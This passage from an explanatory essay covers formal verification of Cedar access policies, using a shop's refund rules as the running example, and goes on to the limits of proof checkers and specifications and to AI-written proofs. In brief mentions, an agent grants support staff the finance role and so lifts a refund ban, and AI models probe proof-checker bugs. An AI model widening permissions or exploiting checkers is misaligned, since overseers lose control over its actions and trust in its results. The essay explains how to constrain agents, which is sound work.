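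The finance manager wants to be sure support staff can never redirect a refund. She has each of the 40 support workers try it 25 times, and Cedar denies all 1,000 attempts. But she hasn't tested anyone who belongs to both support and finance. Policy 2 permits such a person any refund, and policy 3 exempts them. Nobody is in both groups today, but an agent could put all 40 workers in both by giving support staff the finance role, as one did in the earlier example.

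Cedar's analysis tools can find this gap without a test. They turn the policies into a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here it looks for a case in which the person is in support, the refund goes to a different card, at least one permit applies and no forbid applies. All four conditions hold if the person is also in finance, so the tools report that case as a counterexample.

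The manager then has policy 3 rewritten to cover everyone in support, whatever other groups they belong to. In Cedar it might look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal in Team::"support",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
) when { context.card != resource.card };
```

Now the solver's conditions contradict each other, because any refund that a support worker sends to a different card matches the forbid policy. The result holds for every amount and every combination of groups, and for staff the shop hasn't hired yet.

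In an AWS example, someone splits a photo-sharing application's long policy into three tidier ones that appear to mean the same. The comparison tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because a forbid rule on private photos now stops owners from seeing their own. If an agent rewrote the shop's policies, the shop could run this comparison after each change and have a person review it only when the two versions permit different things.

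### How Amazon checked Cedar itself

The shop's proof is useful only if Cedar applies its two rules correctly. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wrote Cedar's core twice, once as a simple model in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs about them, and once as production code in the mainstream language Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code has 15,693. About a quarter of the production code is the parser, which reads the text of policies, and the team did not model it.

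The team proved seven properties of the model, including the two rules above and that the order of the policies never changes a decision. But customers run the Rust code, so the team also generates millions of random policies and requests every day, runs them through both the model and the Rust code, and looks for different answers. It tests some parts of the Rust code separately, including the parser.

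| Step | Bugs found by 2024 | Example of a bug it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Proving properties of the model | 4 | Any fault that exists only in the Rust code |
| Comparing the model with the Rust code | 10 | A Rust error in deciding who belongs to a group |
| Random tests of the Rust code alone | 11 | Crashes on badly formed policies |

One of the four bugs that the proofs uncovered made Cedar's policy checker run forever on inputs so rare that random testing had missed it. The error in group membership is more worrying, since the shop's policies depend on who is in support. The proofs couldn't reveal it because the model was correct, and the random comparison never produced an input that triggered it. The team has fixed all these bugs.

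The comparison also found mistakes in the model, such as rejecting a valid internet address. The two versions also measured the length of a text differently. As with the $200 limit and the two coats, "length" had more than one reasonable meaning, and the team noticed only because it had written the software twice. The team eventually dropped the feature.

Amazon has since proved the analysis tools correct too. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports 158 hours of work on the models and 505 on the proofs, about four months for one person. Once that was done, modelling and proving five analyses took one working day. When Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight sample applications, it found probable mistakes in the policies of three. The production version is also written in Rust, and Amazon tests it daily against the Lean version.

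### What a person still has to read and trust

Somebody has to read the specification, which for the shop means its policies and the statements it wants proved about them, such as "no support worker can refund a different card". The finance manager can judge that statement without reading any Rust or Lean, but she also has to think of it, because the solver checks only the statements it is given.

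The shop also has to trust the proof checker. Lean's is a fairly small program called a kernel, which checks every step, so nobody needs to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. In 2026, AI models became good at finding bugs in such checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that, in response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a bad proof would have to get past several programs. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under heavy human supervision. Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless somebody asked it to.

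People can also misread a checker's approval. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a tiny false proof that Lean appeared to accept. The bug was in Lean's compiler, not its kernel, and the proof used an option that relies on the compiler as well. Anyone who had Lean list the proof's assumptions could see this extra one. Cedar's analysis similarly depends on a solver that Torlak trusts but has not verified.

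The link between the model and the running code is probably the weakest of the three. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026), which proposes a rival method, argues that Cedar's approach moves trust without eliminating it. Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct directly, but found the available tools too limited. That obstacle is shrinking, as De Moura reports that Breitner used one of those tools to prove that a Rust proof checker follows the algorithm of a verified one.

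Even a policy engine with no bugs can be given the wrong action to check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) records a flaw in an adapter that connects web applications to Cedar. The adapter used the whole web address, including any text after a question mark, to decide which action to check, while the application ignored that text. An attacker could get around the permission check by adding such text to the address.

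The refund program must therefore call Cedar for every refund, pass it the true card number and enforce its decision. The shop also needs least-privilege rules that deny the coding agent access to the staff lists, because moving Ana from support to finance would lift the ban on her.

A test of a compression program found two bugs, both outside the boundaries of its proof. Ten AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another agent ran the program 105 million times on hostile inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the program's own code. One bug was in a part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and the other was in the software that runs all Lean programs.

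### Proofs of the wrong thing

The zlib theorem would also be true of a program that did no compression. If "compress" and "decompress" both returned the file unchanged, the original would always come back. The real program does compress, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

Specifications can also be wrong. The shop could prove that its program automatically pays every refund of up to $200 and holds every larger one. The proof would be valid, but the program would still automatically pay the refunds for the two $150 coats. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that proving forces people to make their assumptions explicit. Here, a formal statement would have to apply the limit either to each refund or to each order, but an agent writing the statement could still choose without asking.

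Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it, so a false statement of this kind is fairly safe. The shop's mistake about the coats is more dangerous because the proof succeeds.

Some properties are very hard to state. The shop would like to prove that no refund goes to a fraudster, but a thief with Ana's password can send the same request as Ana. It can prove simpler rules instead, for example that support staff refund only the original card and that refunds never exceed $20,000 a day. But a refund to a customer who returned a box of bricks instead of a coat could still satisfy both rules. Usability is no easier to state. The shop could prove that the refund page always has a button, but only customers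 can show whether they notice it.

### How well AI writes proofs and specifications

In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust programs) and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof. On an older Dafny test, where the program already existed, success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the 96% combines the results of all the models tested and that the best single model reached about 89%.

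The Lean figure is now well out of date. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites an agent that proved 94% of the goals in a benchmark drawn from real verification projects. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (October 2026) reported success rates of up to 100% on two of five Lean benchmarks. These tests differ, so the numbers don't form a single trend, but the improvement is large.

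Proof costs vary widely. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports an average of $0.36 to $1.03 for each small claim its agent tried to prove. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* uses another system's average of $12.60 per goal to estimate that proofs for seL4, a verified operating-system core, would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. A refund program is far smaller. If it needed 200 proofs at $12.60 each, the shop would pay about $2,500, though it might have to pay to redo some of them after each change.

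AI can also write specifications cheaply. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of $0.62 and 28 minutes per program, and contrasts this with a project that took people five months. Cedar provides some of the best evidence on a separate question, whether the specifications match what people meant. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes Cedar policies and corrects them using Cedar's tools. The system met the formal target in all 221 tasks that provided one. On 200 other cases, it matched the intended policy 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote policies directly.

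The system also worked from written requirements for healthcare, education and conference management. It could express 85.4% of the requests and decided 99.3% of those correctly, so it was right on about 85% overall, compared with about 35% for direct generation. Most of the system's failures therefore came from turning the written requirements into a formal description, and a person who knows the business can help with that.

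*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) goes further and has agents write the program, the specification and the proof from a plain-language request. The proof then shows that the program fits the agents' reading of the request. If nobody checks that reading, the firm has the same problem as when one model both writes and judges code.

### Why business software seldom has a short statement

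On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that people can trust the proof because experts had already vetted the short statement it proves, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

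Even in mathematics, the statement of a theorem can be long. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Business software is usually harder to specify. A full specification of a payroll app would have to include tax rules, overtime, sick pay and every customer's exceptions. It could be nearly as long as the program, and it would change whenever the law did. Approving 5,000 lines of specification would be about as hard as approving 5,000 lines of code. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast one gives the same results. An auditor who recomputes invoices with her own simple program does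 something similar without the proof. In both cases, somebody still has to understand the simple program.

A firm can instead prove a few short statements about the failures it fears most. The payroll maker could prove that no business can change another's records, and the shop could prove that refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. Scenario tests can cover much of the rest.

Software companies are starting to use this method to restrict agents themselves. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's system for confining agents is adopting Cedar partly because a computer can compare two sets of policies. Google offers proofs for its own policy language, partly because agents now write such policies (*Securing the agentic era*, 2026). *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an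 Amazon service that blocks agents' actions that violate a company's rules. Such rules can keep an agent from deleting a database, but they don't show whether the refund code it writes is correct.
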